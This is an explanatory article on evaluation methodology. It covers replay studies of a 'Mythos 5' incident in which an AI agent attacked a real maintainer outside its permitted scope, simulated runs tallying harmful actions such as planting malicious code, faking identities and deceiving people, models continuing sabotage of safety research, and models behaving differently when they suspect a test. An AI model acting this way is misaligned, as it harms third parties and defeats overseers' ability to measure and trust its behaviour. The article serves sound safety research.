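In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced a follow-up to the July incident, with full results in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The agent's program had periodically replaced its long history with a summary, and the replays started from a summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Each model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. The researchers ran 225 replays per model, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16.

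Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, so its true rate of continuing from that point is probably above 86%. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). "Continuing" includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action.

The researchers also used the same summaries to ask the models direct questions. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

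Even the replays with no clarifications did not reproduce the original situation exactly. The agent's own summary had used words such as "persona" for real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words in every version. The summary also recorded earlier steps of the attack. The replays therefore measure how often a model continues an attack already under way, not how often it starts one.

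### New simulated runs and the 82% figure

Anthropic also reenacted the incidents in 150 new runs in a simulated environment, rather than replaying a transcript. Each run gave Mythos 5 a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, while another model played the environment and tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that in 82% of the runs Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In every harmful run, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

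Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar evaluation with 100 scenarios, each starting from an invented summary of failed attempts at the task. They counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
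| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The results of the two evaluations differ by a factor of about 30 for Opus 5 and about 110 for Mythos 5.1. This is partly because Anthropic counts a wider range of actions, but the scenarios also differ, and neither set is a random sample of the work agents do.

Still, 100 scenarios support a general claim much better than one incident does. If 20% of the variance lies between situations, five runs in each of 100 scenarios are equivalent to about 278 independent runs, while replays from a single point are equivalent to at most five. Some models also behaved differently in the scenarios than in the replays. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays, but it never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs across the scenarios.

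### Models that take over sabotaged work

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that UK AISI ran in April 2026, using 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In one test, the model did the whole task itself. In the other, a separate model first wrote a history in which the agent planned sabotage and began to carry it out. The researchers cut this history at various points and presented it to the tested model as its own past work.

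| Model | Started sabotage by itself | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the first column do not rule out rare sabotage. Even one clean run in each of 297 randomly chosen scenarios would be compatible with a sabotage rate of up to about 1%. The second column can't rule it out either, because it covers only cases where sabotage has already begun. UK AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but the relationship is unknown.

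The continuation rate is directly relevant when one model takes over another's unfinished work. If 1 in 10,000 of the histories Mythos Preview received contained sabotage like that in the test, it would actively continue the sabotage in about 7 of every million handovers.

### From a replay rate to a deployment rate

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic also replayed the July incident. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays. Yet only 21% of its original runs contained any unsanctioned action at all. The two figures are compatible because most runs may never have reached a similar point. Over complete runs,

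P(harm) = P(reach) × P(harm | reach) + P(not reach) × P(harm | not reach)

where "reach" means getting to a situation like the one where the replays start. Replays from one transcript estimate P(harm | reach) for a single example of that situation, and they provide no estimate of the other terms. Suppose the 83% held for every such situation and there were no other route to the attack. If one run in ten reached such a situation, the overall rate would be 8.3%. If one in 100,000 did, it would be about 8 in a million.

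Unlike splitting, a replay study measures only the last stage. The example is also unlikely to be typical, because investigators chose it knowing that harm had followed.

A developer has to estimate P(reach) from ordinary runs, and the estimate depends on which runs count as ordinary. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found six of the seven incident runs, a rate of about 4 in 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and the seven runs are about 1.5 in 100 million of those. Neither figure is a deployment rate, since customers use the models for different tasks and with safeguards switched on. To estimate a deployment rate, a developer could take a random sample of deployment transcripts, count how many reach the relevant kind of situation, and run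 continuations from several of those.

### Comparing models from the same point

Replays are better suited to comparisons, because every edit or model starts from the same history. Anthropic restarted nine models just before the harmful step in each of three transcripts and sampled one turn. The table shows how often the model did not proceed in three of the comparisons.

| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
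|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the transcript | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe on one transcript and as bad as the original model on another. Comparing models on a single transcript can therefore rank them differently than comparing them on many.

The choice of transcripts also biases the comparison against the original model, because investigators picked points where that model had gone on to cause harm. Even if all the models were equally risky overall, the original one would tend to look worst on its own transcript.

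The other models continue a history that they might never have produced. A more cautious model might have stopped hundreds of actions earlier, so its response at action 67 reveals little about what it would do in a full run. It might also continue the attack because the history presents the earlier steps as its own. For these reasons, Anthropic considers runs from the beginning a better test of a model's tendencies. In the sabotage tests, by contrast, continuing another model's work was part of what the Institute wanted to study.

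Models may also recognise that a replay isn't real. In 89% of runs on the Institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often recognised the simulation.

This can bias a measured rate in either direction. A model may act more recklessly if it thinks nothing is real, or more carefully if it suspects its behaviour is being tested. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of replays when they suspect nothing and never when they suspect a test. If the older model never suspects a test and the newer model suspects one in 60% of replays, their measured rates will be 20% and 8%, although they would behave identically in a real situation. The Institute can't tell how much of the improvement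 in newer Claude models comes from suspecting tests more often.

Models don't always mention their suspicion, so leaving out the replays in which they do would not solve the problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of the scenario runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.
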